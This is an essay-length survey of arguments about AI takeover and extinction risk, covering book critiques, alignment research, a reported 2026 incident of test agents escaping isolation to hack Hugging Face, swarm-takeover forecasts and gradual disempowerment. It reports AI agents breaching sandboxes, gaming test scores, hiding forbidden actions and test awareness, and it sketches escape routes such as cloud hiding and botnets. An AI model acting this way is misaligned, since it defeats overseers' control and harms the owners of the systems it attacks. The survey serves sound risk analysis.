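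Grace's examples are more convincing about a single, slightly superhuman AI than about the superintelligence in the book. Differences in IQ between people are tiny compared with the difference between an amateur chess player and Stockfish. She also thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating with one another. A million cooperating copies of an AI would be more like a society than one genius. And companies might themselves give AI systems the money, laboratories and access to other computers that they lack.

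The chess analogy rests on two more unstated assumptions. The first is that the AI and people are opponents. In chess, one side can win only if the other loses, so the analogy can't show that an AI would want to fight people in the first place. The second is that the human plays alone. An amateur who could ask another copy of Stockfish for advice would be hard to beat, and Grace likewise compares AI agents with people who have their own advanced AI tools. That defense works only if the tools are honest, which depends on whether training gives AI the drives that developers intend.

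The chess analogy is a good reason not to count on outwitting a superintelligence that is already free and hostile. It is much weaker evidence that an AI would become both, or that it would win from any starting position.

### How wrong would its values have to be?

No training is perfect, so an AI's drives will never exactly match what its developers intended. Yudkowsky has long argued that human values are fragile. In one of his examples, an AI has every human value except a dislike of boredom, and it creates a future where the same perfect moment repeats forever.

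Grace replies that leaving out a whole value is different from getting all of them slightly wrong. A child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, and the result would look terrible. But AI systems that learn from photographs almost never leave it out, and nearly all the faces they produce look normal. Grace thinks that if an AI learned human values as well as it learns faces, it might carry out her values better than she does. People also disagree about what matters, so a world run by an AI with values inside the normal human range might be no worse than one run by another person.

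This is a strong argument against the claim that any error is fatal. But developers can look directly at a generated face, whereas in training they usually judge an AI's behavior, not its values. An AI that learned to please its trainers could earn the same score as one that shared their values. Grace recognizes the danger that an AI might understand its situation and pretend to have the right values, in which case its real ones could be almost anything. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, also think existing alignment techniques are probably inadequate. They argue that earlier work already answers her objections, or that a slight change to the argument for danger avoids them.

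Yudkowsky and Soares are also confident because they see human values as a tiny target among all possible goals. *IABIED Book Review* compares this to a lottery, where a player who has no idea which number will win can still be almost certain of losing. The comparison works only if training resembles a random draw. Critics point out that a similar argument would imply that neural networks can't learn anything useful, since countless formulas fit any set of examples and nearly all of them fail on new ones. Yet networks regularly succeed on new examples, because training makes some solutions more likely than others.

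The same critics dislike the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only genes, which contain very little of what a person learns in a lifetime, but training adjusts every connection in a network directly. On this view, AI training is more like a child learning values than a species evolving them. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* also objects that sucralose brings people closer to evolution's "goal", and avoiding sugar can indeed be healthy for people who have plenty to eat. Contraception is a better example for the book's argument, because it directly reduces the number of children people have.

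Evidence from real models suggests that their unintended drives are more human than alien. Collier notes that "Sydney", a version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that the book cites as strange, behaved like a jealous lover toward a married journalist. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay that *IABIED Book Review* quotes, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu also say the book's evidence of "alien drives" fits human drives better. They compare the book's method to theology because it makes few predictions that anyone could test before a superintelligence exists.

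Changing Lanes' *Book Review* describes an experiment that fits this pattern. Anthropic asked models to grade transcripts. When it told them that a bad grade would lead to punishment for the author, they gave good grades about 74% of the time. When it told them that a good grade would lead to punishment, they gave good grades only 3% of the time. The reviewer had criticized the book for never showing that a capable AI must want anything, but now thinks AIs may be starting to want things. If so, the models' apparent wish to spare someone from punishment is one that people would easily recognize.

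Humanlike drives weaken the claim that a superintelligence would have no use at all for people, though human history shows that such drives don't guarantee safety. Transformer's *Book Review* criticizes the book for not explaining why humans keep monkeys around. They do so partly because some people like monkeys. An AI that had picked up even a little concern for people from human writing might keep some of them alive, but they could still be permanently disempowered.

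### One try or many?

Collier's main objection is that the book hardly defends the idea of a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it very quickly. She thinks the claim that "humanity only gets one shot at the real test" depends on this idea. If AI improves steadily, each generation will resemble the one before it, and developers can learn from failures that do not kill everyone. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff. Collier thinks that at least the authors' certainty does.

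Each of them is partly right. Even with slow progress, some AI will be the first that could defeat humanity if it tried, and good behavior by weaker systems doesn't prove that it will also behave well. But slow progress would give researchers many systems almost as capable, and some of those might misbehave in ways that revealed the danger. METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast in October 2026 suggests that developers may have less time between generations, but it is not evidence of a single leap like Sable's.

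The philosopher Will MacAskill, another critic of the book, considers AI takeover an enormously important risk and has put its probability at 1–10%. He argues that developers can test models in many different situations before relying on them. A defender of the book answered that Yudkowsky and Soares consider present safety research relevant but insufficient. MacAskill then asked how they could be so sure that it would remain insufficient, even with extra time and help from advanced AI.

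This disagreement affects what people should do. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt, and would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. MacAskill would pursue many partial measures at once, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. He worries that demands for a ban lead people to dismiss the whole subject.

The book's near-certainty is its weakest feature. Almost nobody disputes that developers grow AI systems, but the other four premises are uncertain. If each had a 90% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the conclusion would have a probability of about 66%. To reach 95%, the four would have to average almost 99%. Even a probability well below the near-certainty in the title would be good reason to be afraid.

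### Does training instill the intended goals?

The claim about drives is the easiest of the four to study, because researchers can train models and see what results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an attempt to have AI agents do this work. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, were asked to reduce ten known failures, including deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong), in small open models.

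Teams of five agents worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip, and received a score based on three to five tests. The agents could see and build on one another's results, but they were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. A method was disqualified if it clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

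The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Experienced human researchers had suggested methods for seven of the failures. On those seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one, although the humans had no chance to revise their ideas. When agents worked toward only one test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. The coin game showed the same problem with narrow training, and more varied training can produce behavior closer to what developers want.

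In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best attempt, which used only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% for alignment in automated audits. The version Anthropic released scored 72%.

These results count against the view that developers have almost no influence over how an AI turns out. But Chen and colleagues measured behavior, which Yudkowsky and Soares already expect training to improve. The study did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Its method also requires a test for each failure, so it can't fix a problem that nobody has discovered. Agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a better score by chance.

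Developers also still fail to get the behavior they intend from the models they use themselves. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey works at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Such research might distinguish an AI that has the intended goals from one that merely behaves as if it did.

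So far it can do this only in part. Lindsey's team had hoped to explain the mechanisms of neural networks completely, but this proved difficult. In December 2026 the team announced that it was concentrating on work that could improve safety within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe in words a list of numbers from inside the model, and a second copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have preserved much of the information.

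With this method, they found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed that it was being tested but did not say so. A developer would need to know this to judge whether good behavior in a test was sincere. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

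The need for them is growing because it is getting harder to rely on reading what an AI writes to itself. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Neither model reasons the way Sable does.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread early evidence as showing that networks are hopelessly tangled, and that they can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of adjustable numbers. He calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, developers could inspect much of what they had grown, but would still have to work out which goals, if any, the neurons together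 produce.

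## The 2026 warning that AI agents could take over the internet

Sable's escape is fiction, but in July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI reached the internet without permission and broke into another company's servers. Two months later, Amodei warned that a more capable swarm of agents might soon take over the entire internet. His scenario is only a few sentences long, but it is easier than most to compare with the evidence because it has a date and starts from a real event.

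### The July incident

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) said that it had reduced their safeguards to find out how much they could do, and that it ran such tests in a "highly isolated environment". The agents escaped the environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test answers. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion.

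According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the activity that led to the break-in began on 8 July, and an alert on 19 July made OpenAI investigate. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data, but the company called it a "warning shot". The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, which investigated separately, found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Some agents risked their own test results to try things that might help the group, according to Franzen's *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (2026).

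Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI's, reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means.

### What Amodei predicted

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei described the July agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". He acknowledged that they had hurt nobody and done little economic damage, but he thought a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could have been catastrophic. Because AI was improving so fast, he feared that such a swarm might be able to seize control of the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, using a "persistent botnet", and might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave this as one of two main reasons for AI companies to slow down.

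A botnet is a network of devices that someone has infected and secretly controls from a distance. In March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and routers, according to DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese article about Amodei's warning. The operators rented the devices out to other criminals, who used them to overwhelm websites with traffic.

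The period Amodei gave, March to September 2027, has not started yet. He wrote about what a swarm could do and gave no probability that one would do it. If September 2027 passes without such an attack, he could still have been right about the danger, because companies might have taken better precautions or been lucky. Tests of what AI agents can do are therefore a fairer check on his warning than whether an attack happens.

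Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, points out that Amodei gave few details of how a takeover would happen. To get there from the July incident, a swarm would need at least five steps:

1. The agents become much better at hacking without becoming better behaved.
2. They keep running outside their developer's systems.
3. They get enough computing power.
4. They spread across many different kinds of network.
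5. Defenders fail to stop them.

### Better hackers, similar behavior

The first step has the most evidence. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Unlike in earlier tests, it did not plant a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

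GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the July incident, but an unreleased research model of similar scale did most of the hacking. The institute did not test that research model on Zero Energy, so exactly how much better the newer models are than the July swarm is unknown. But by mid-November OpenAI had a model that could reliably do what one of the July models could not do at all. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber agency, responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

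The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't describe what the public versions would do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders matters most for Amodei's scenario, because a security team stopped the July agents at Hugging Face.

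Amodei also assumed that the agents' behavior would not improve along with their skill. The AI Security Institute had tested this in September in simulations, where another AI model simulated the outside world so that nothing real could be harmed. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model, asked only to complete a security test, carried out attacks nobody had approved, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or the earlier GPT-5.5. The institute had again switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, but the result is still evidence against the hope that more capable models would automatically respect limits.

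Some security experts blame OpenAI more than AI for the July incident. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Vishal Misra, a Columbia University computer scientist, who called the security of the test environments "extremely lax" and said the agents did exactly what OpenAI had trained them to do. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, attributed the incident to negligence rather than a super-capable AI going rogue.

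They are probably right that stricter security would have prevented the break-in, so the incident is weak evidence that AI can escape any confinement. But tests at four companies went wrong in one summer, so lax security can't have been rare. Misra's other point is compatible with Amodei's fear. The July agents resemble the imaginary agent that steals computers to calculate more digits of pi. They attacked a stranger's servers because it seemed a good way to pass a test, and a more skilled swarm could do far more damage for an equally narrow reason.

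### Somewhere to run

The July agents did not manage the second step. OpenAI could still end the test runs, and it deactivated the research model. Coxon, the researcher whose resignation drew much attention in September, said that a kill switch would probably still work on many AI systems, but he thought it might fail against a swarm on "an internet-wide hacking run" (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*).

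John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that he would take the fear more seriously if there were evidence that a model could copy itself onto other systems. If people shut down such a model in one place, it might then appear in another country. He called this "completely unrealistic" for now, because the most capable models need massive data centers and few places could host them.

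Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technologies, described how an AI might get around this. It could run on a cloud company's computers, either by paying for them or by hiding among the programs of unsuspecting customers. Its developer could then no longer switch it off. From there it could break into more hardware or obtain money, for example in Bitcoin.

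Aguirre's answer explains how a swarm might get its first outside computers, but not how it would get enough of them to take over the internet or why the cloud company wouldn't notice. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, raised a related point about cost with Sabin. An ordinary botnet costs little to run, but an AI swarm needs a model and a lot of computing power, which Lee called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If the swarm uses a commercial model, the provider can monitor it and cut it off. An open model removes that control, but somebody still has to pay for the computing.

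The Zero Energy results give a rough idea of how much money and how many agents a takeover would require. At $168 per network, breaking into a million similar networks would cost $168 million, less than a thousandth of the damage Amodei had in mind. At 15.4 hours per network, finishing within 30 days would take more than 21,000 agents working at once, about 30 times as many as attacked Hugging Face. Many real networks would be easier to break into than Zero Energy, and well-defended ones would be harder. Money would not stop a government, or an AI that stole its computing power, but an operation of this size would be hard to hide.

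A swarm would need less hardware if it controlled devices remotely instead of copying itself to each one. A hijacked camera can't run a large AI model, for example, but it can carry out commands from one. A few thousand agents in one data center might therefore control millions of devices, which weakens Thickstun's objection. But people could then stop the swarm by shutting down that data center. To survive a shutdown, the swarm would need copies in many places, each with its own supply of scarce chips. This makes "persistent" the hardest part of Amodei's prediction to support.

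### Spreading faster than defenders can respond

Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, told Sabin that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible, and expensive, even for AI agents. The internet consists of many separate networks that use different technologies, so a way into one often doesn't work on another. There is little evidence that AI could overcome this. In one case, researchers at the company Calif used AI models to help build a program that could spread by itself between accounts on the messaging app WeChat, but people directed the work and it involved only one app.

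A swarm might not have to break into every network, because many networks rely on the same suppliers. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said that agents could have a global effect by compromising a few widely used software providers. In 2024 a faulty update from one cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world. It was an accident, and an attacker trying to cause the same disruption would first have to get past the supplier's defenses.

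The July incident gives mixed evidence about defenders. Hugging Face caught the agents, but OpenAI's alert came 11 days after the activity began. One of OpenAI's teams had seen signs of similar behavior in late May, before security leaders understood what it meant.

In September, software makers were fixing flaws at a record rate, but officials had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. In November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes attackers who combine automated hacking tools with cheap open models. The effects ranged from outages to attackers gaining control of victims' systems. The security company CrowdStrike is following dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. In an attack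 on a healthcare organization in Argentina, an agent with only rudimentary instructions found a way in within 90 minutes.

The NCSC also gave reasons for calm. It said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The tools are also noisy and easy for defenders to detect, although Martin (2026) notes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that later tools may be stealthier. A swarm trying to spread everywhere at once would be especially hard to hide.

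But advice that would stop an attack helps only those who follow it, and Ortutay reports that schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to repair their software and build defenses. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defenses are not yet reliable enough. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Horne blamed old weaknesses that AI can now find on a huge scale. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. This forecast is serious but much narrower than Amodei's, and it doesn't require any AI to act against its users' wishes.

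### What "take over" would mean

Dhamani thought it more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice. If it means controlling most of the world's networks, the evidence so far gives little reason to expect it by September 2027. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and compared such warnings to science fiction plots.

But "take over" could also mean that a swarm gets into many important systems, disrupts them repeatedly, and is very hard to remove completely. This is much more plausible. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti told Sabin that a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous", since thousands of agents making fairly good decisions very quickly could cause serious disruption. Madduluri thought persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars in damage. Amodei's estimate is higher, but for the same kind of harm.

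Hundreds of billions of dollars is less than the trillion that Carlsmith's fourth premise requires. Attacks on power, water or hospitals could also kill people, but Amodei gave no estimate of deaths. He put a date only on costly disruption, and his scenario would lead to extinction only with further steps that he did not describe.

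## Gradual disempowerment: losing control without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI ever attacked anyone or disobeyed an order. In its scenario, companies and governments replace people with AI because it does the work better or more cheaply. The economy, the state and culture then depend less on people and gradually stop serving human interests.

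The argument assumes that societies look after their members partly because they need them. A government that ruins its people loses taxpayers and soldiers, and a company that mistreats its staff loses workers. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper and used to lead a team at Anthropic, said on the podcast of the careers organization 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed."

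### Three systems that need people

People influence what companies produce by working, managing and spending their wages. If AI could do nearly every job more cheaply, people would lose most of this influence. Economists might answer that there will always be some work for humans, just as a lawyer who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but he expects people to be so slow and unreliable compared with AI that employing them would cost more than their work was worth. Investors would then get better returns from machines than from educating people.

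People may start to lose control while they still have their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-life chatbot use, argues that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If these teams win business but their work reflects their human members' values less and less, important decisions could drift away from what people want.

States need people to pay taxes and to fight. Duvenaud argues that democracy spread mainly because countries that educated and freed their citizens had stronger economies and armies. This reading is disputable, since moral beliefs and campaigns for the vote also mattered, but the argument requires only that the need for citizens helped support democracy. Armies are an important case because human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026)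 asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons could allow for such disobedience.

Culture has always needed people to create it and pass it on, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. This check weakens if AI produces most of what people read and watch, keeps many of them company, and increasingly exchanges ideas with other AI.

Each of these changes can speed up the others. Companies that earn their money from AI can pay for lobbying against limits on it. A government that depends on those companies has reason to side with them, and AI-made media can persuade voters that the limits are old-fashioned. Kulveit and colleagues add that states could use AI to influence how people think and behave, which would make it harder for people to organize resistance.

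### A state that no longer needs wages

Suppose a government collects $80 billion a year from taxes on wages and $20 billion from taxes on companies, and is considering a ban on strikes and protests. The ban would lead some people to emigrate or work less, which would cut revenue from wages by 10%, or $8 billion. Fewer disruptions would raise revenue from companies by only 2%, or $0.4 billion.

Now suppose AI does most of the work. The government collects $300 billion, of which $285 billion comes from companies that run on AI and $15 billion from wages. The same ban would cost the government $1.5 billion and bring in $5.7 billion, leaving it $4.2 billion ahead.

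The citizens might be richer than before, because the government could afford to pay everyone a generous income. They might also vote out any government that proposed the ban. But the government's financial incentive to respect their freedom has reversed.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this situation to countries that live on oil, such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. Its claim that most of their citizens live in abject poverty is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both governments share oil money with their citizens but give them little political power, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Norway, however, was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so a country with strong institutions may be able to keep them when its source of income changes.

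The same paper recommends that governments tax the use of AI now, before they lose their incentive to look after people. But the tax would make governments more dependent on AI for income, and it would protect people only as long as they could still decide how governments spent the money.

### Which steps change

The classic takeover Sotala describes requires an AI that has hostile aims, prepares in secret and rapidly becomes more capable. Gradual disempowerment could occur even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, in full view of the public, and AI improved at an ordinary pace. If AI spread as slowly as electricity did, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the process could still happen over several decades.

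But the scenario requires other steps. One is that anyone who holds back loses out to competitors. Suppose two companies start out the same size. One has people review its AI's decisions and grows by 5% a year, while the other lets its AI decide and grows by 10%. After 20 years the careful company makes up 28% of their combined size, and after 50 years only 9%. But by then it has also grown to more than 11 times its original size, so slower growth alone doesn't destroy it. Its rival would also have to take something it needs, such as its customers or its electricity.

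The pressure is greater between armies, because the slower side may lose a war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* argues that failing to adopt a superior military AI can look irresponsible, and that once armies adopt such systems, operations may become too complex for people to oversee.

People must also fail to correct the problem. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes one reason they might. Companies keep the profits from automation but leave others to bear much of the risk of a disaster, so they automate more than is safe. Meanwhile, AI takes over the junior jobs in which people used to learn, so fewer experts remain to check its work. The result is a "Hollow Economy" with enormous activity and little human control. The model also includes forces that could prevent this outcome, such as using AI to train new experts faster.

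Finally, the loss of control must be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people who hand decisions to AI may still have the final say, the option of replacing the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. All realistic ways to regain control would have to disappear in every country. This is the hardest step to support with evidence, because nobody can observe that a loss of power will last forever.

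### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, large-scale event, such as an attack by a superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it might once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which each emission does little harm but the total can do a great deal.

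Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Faked videos and constant surveillance have destroyed trust. Criminals have taken control of household devices and use them to attack power and communication networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments busy with their own crises cannot organize a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

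Kasirzadeh's scenario is also gradual, but in it institutions become fragile and break, whereas the institutions Kulveit and colleagues describe may work extremely well without serving people. Better protection for power grids would help against Kasirzadeh's scenario but do almost nothing about a rich, stable state that ignores its citizens.

She considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but economies recovered from it, so it doesn't support the claim that a collapse would be permanent.

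Her distinction is more useful for deciding what to monitor. She recommends central, international control of the most advanced AI development for decisive risks, and a network of regulators for accumulative ones. These regulators would watch different parts of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks that could bring down the whole banking system. A regulator who saw only job losses or only cyberattacks could easily miss the danger of the two combined.

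### Who would do the killing?

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts scenarios by who intends to kill and includes one story for each category. Omnicide means the killing of all or almost all humans. A scenario that fits several categories belongs to the earliest one in the list. An omnicide counts as intentional if someone intends to kill some people, even if most of the deaths are a side effect.

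| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and become most of the world's workers, consumers and voters. Solar panels and machinery replace farms, and most of the remaining people starve. |
| States | Countries program fleets of drones to strike back automatically when an enemy crosses a line. Each counterattack crosses another line, and the fighting grows into a world war. |
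| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments. One company releases a lethal disease and keeps the vaccine to protect its staff and to use in negotiations, which fail. |
| Individuals | Small groups that want humanity to die out rehearse an attack in simulated worlds until they have solved every problem, and then carry it out. |
| AI | A social media AI bribes and frightens an employee into giving it a more capable system, and the two take over. Once their economy no longer needs people, they use the survivors as raw material. |

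The list is complete by definition, since either somebody intends to kill or nobody does, but we can't use it to judge how likely any route is. It does show that making an AI always obey its owners would not be enough to keep people safe. Obedience would help prevent the last story, but an obedient AI would be very useful to the company with the disease and the small groups with their simulations.

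Several of the stories also stop short of extinction. The drones kill almost all humans, and the company's vaccinated employees would presumably survive. The story in which nobody intends to kill is the closest to gradual disempowerment, but even there the robots kill violent protesters as pests. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave out extinction through falling birth rates, because nobody would be killed. Their list therefore would not include a powerless humanity that slowly died out.

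### Would owners and voters lose control?

Many critics doubt that the legal owners of AI companies would lose control. In a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment*, a reader on the forum LessWrong points out that shareholders today often know little about the companies they own but still receive the profits. The reader asks how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and what would stop a politician from winning votes by promising to feed people instead of building more AI. On this view, a few people would probably become extremely powerful, but humanity as a whole would not lose control.

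*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a type of corporation for AI agents, makes a similar point about ownership. A human owner will not want an AI to spend the corporation's money on aims the owner does not share. Governments could also redistribute some of the profits to people who lose their jobs.

Duvenaud replies that English aristocrats owned the land and had the best political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. He thinks humans who owned an economy they neither ran nor understood would be just as vulnerable, although he admits he has no "slam-dunk story" of how they would lose everything.

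These examples show that a group can keep formal ownership while losing real power. But the factory owners and members of parliament who gained power were also people. For humanity as a whole to lose out, the new wealth would have to go to AI systems that could own it or control how it was used. One of the paper's authors told the LessWrong reader that he expected such protections to break down first over legal rights for AI. In Critch and Tsimerman's story too, people become powerless after robots gain rights and start to vote. Whether governments let AI systems own property and vote is therefore one of the most important things to watch.

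If power went instead to a few human owners, everyone else would be in much the same position as under the committee in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, with little reason to be reassured that their rulers were human.

Voters might also object long before they lost their vote. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing societies that slide toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that the feedback loops in their scenarios only make things worse, whereas real people organize, protest and change their minds. He expects that merely anticipating very advanced AI could cause major social conflict, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

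The reaction to Coxon's resignation suggests that people would notice, but resistance might not restore their power. Duvenaud imagines 30% or 40% of the population out of work, with plenty of time to block roads and demand a larger share of the income from AI. A government that no longer needed them might respond by taking away their freedoms. He also expects politicians to promise to protect jobs and then find no practical way to do it without falling behind other countries.

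Both outcomes are possible, and timing probably matters a great deal, because a general strike is a powerful threat while an economy runs on human labor and nearly useless afterward. Jedlička's criticism is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth and unnoticed, but the public could still lose the conflict.

### Could aligned AI defend its users?

If everyone had an AI that faithfully served them, it could warn them that they were losing power and suggest what to do. Several of the LessWrong commenters think this would prevent complete disempowerment. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could even be good, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and a wiser AI might give them more effective control over their lives.

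Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions is not enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. For example, a company director's AI might correctly warn that automating everything will eventually leave people powerless, but also correctly advise that the company will go bankrupt if it alone refuses to automate. Duvenaud adds that governments are unlikely to let citizens have AI powerful enough to organize a coup or an effective protest, and will keep the most capable models for themselves.

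People can also want things that harm them later. Another LessWrong commenter observes that someone may prefer not to think about a problem or not to cause trouble. An AI could respect this preference while the person's situation got worse. Developers could build AI that pushed its users to be wiser, but then the AI would be partly in control.

Aligned AI would still make the scenario considerably less likely. It could help people design treaties and verify compliance, which would weaken the competition that drives the process. It would also give people more time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that once an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup is an obvious danger, it may be too late to stop it, whereas people might be able to deal with gradual problems as they appear. This advantage lasts only while voters have real power and enough experts can tell what the AI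 is doing.

### From powerlessness to extinction

Duvenaud expects the early stages of disempowerment to look good for the average person, with cheaper goods and better services, and thinks this period could last a long time.

He believes the danger would come later, when the machine economy had grown so much that land or energy became scarce. He imagines a family living in luxury on one acre. The same land and sunlight could support millions of virtual beings. The rest of society might consider those beings more deserving and come to see keeping the family alive as "criminally decadent". Kulveit and colleagues also stress that human flourishing takes substantial resources. Farming alone uses more than a third of the world's land.

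Duvenaud puts the probability of doom by 2100 at 70–80%, but by "doom" he means the destruction of much of what humanity values, which could happen without extinction. For humans to go extinct, the economy would have to keep growing until it hit physical limits, and the law would have to stop protecting people's property. Those in charge, whether human or AI, would also have to decide against setting aside even a small part of the Earth for people, like the reserves people now keep for other species.

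## The RAND study of whether AI could kill everyone

Few scenario writers explain how an AI would kill everyone. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tried to find out in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 report from the RAND Corporation. RAND is an American research organization best known for its Cold War work on preventing nuclear catastrophe.

Michael Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. A single convincing scenario would have disproved this, but failing to find one is less conclusive because an AI might use a method that the three researchers did not consider.

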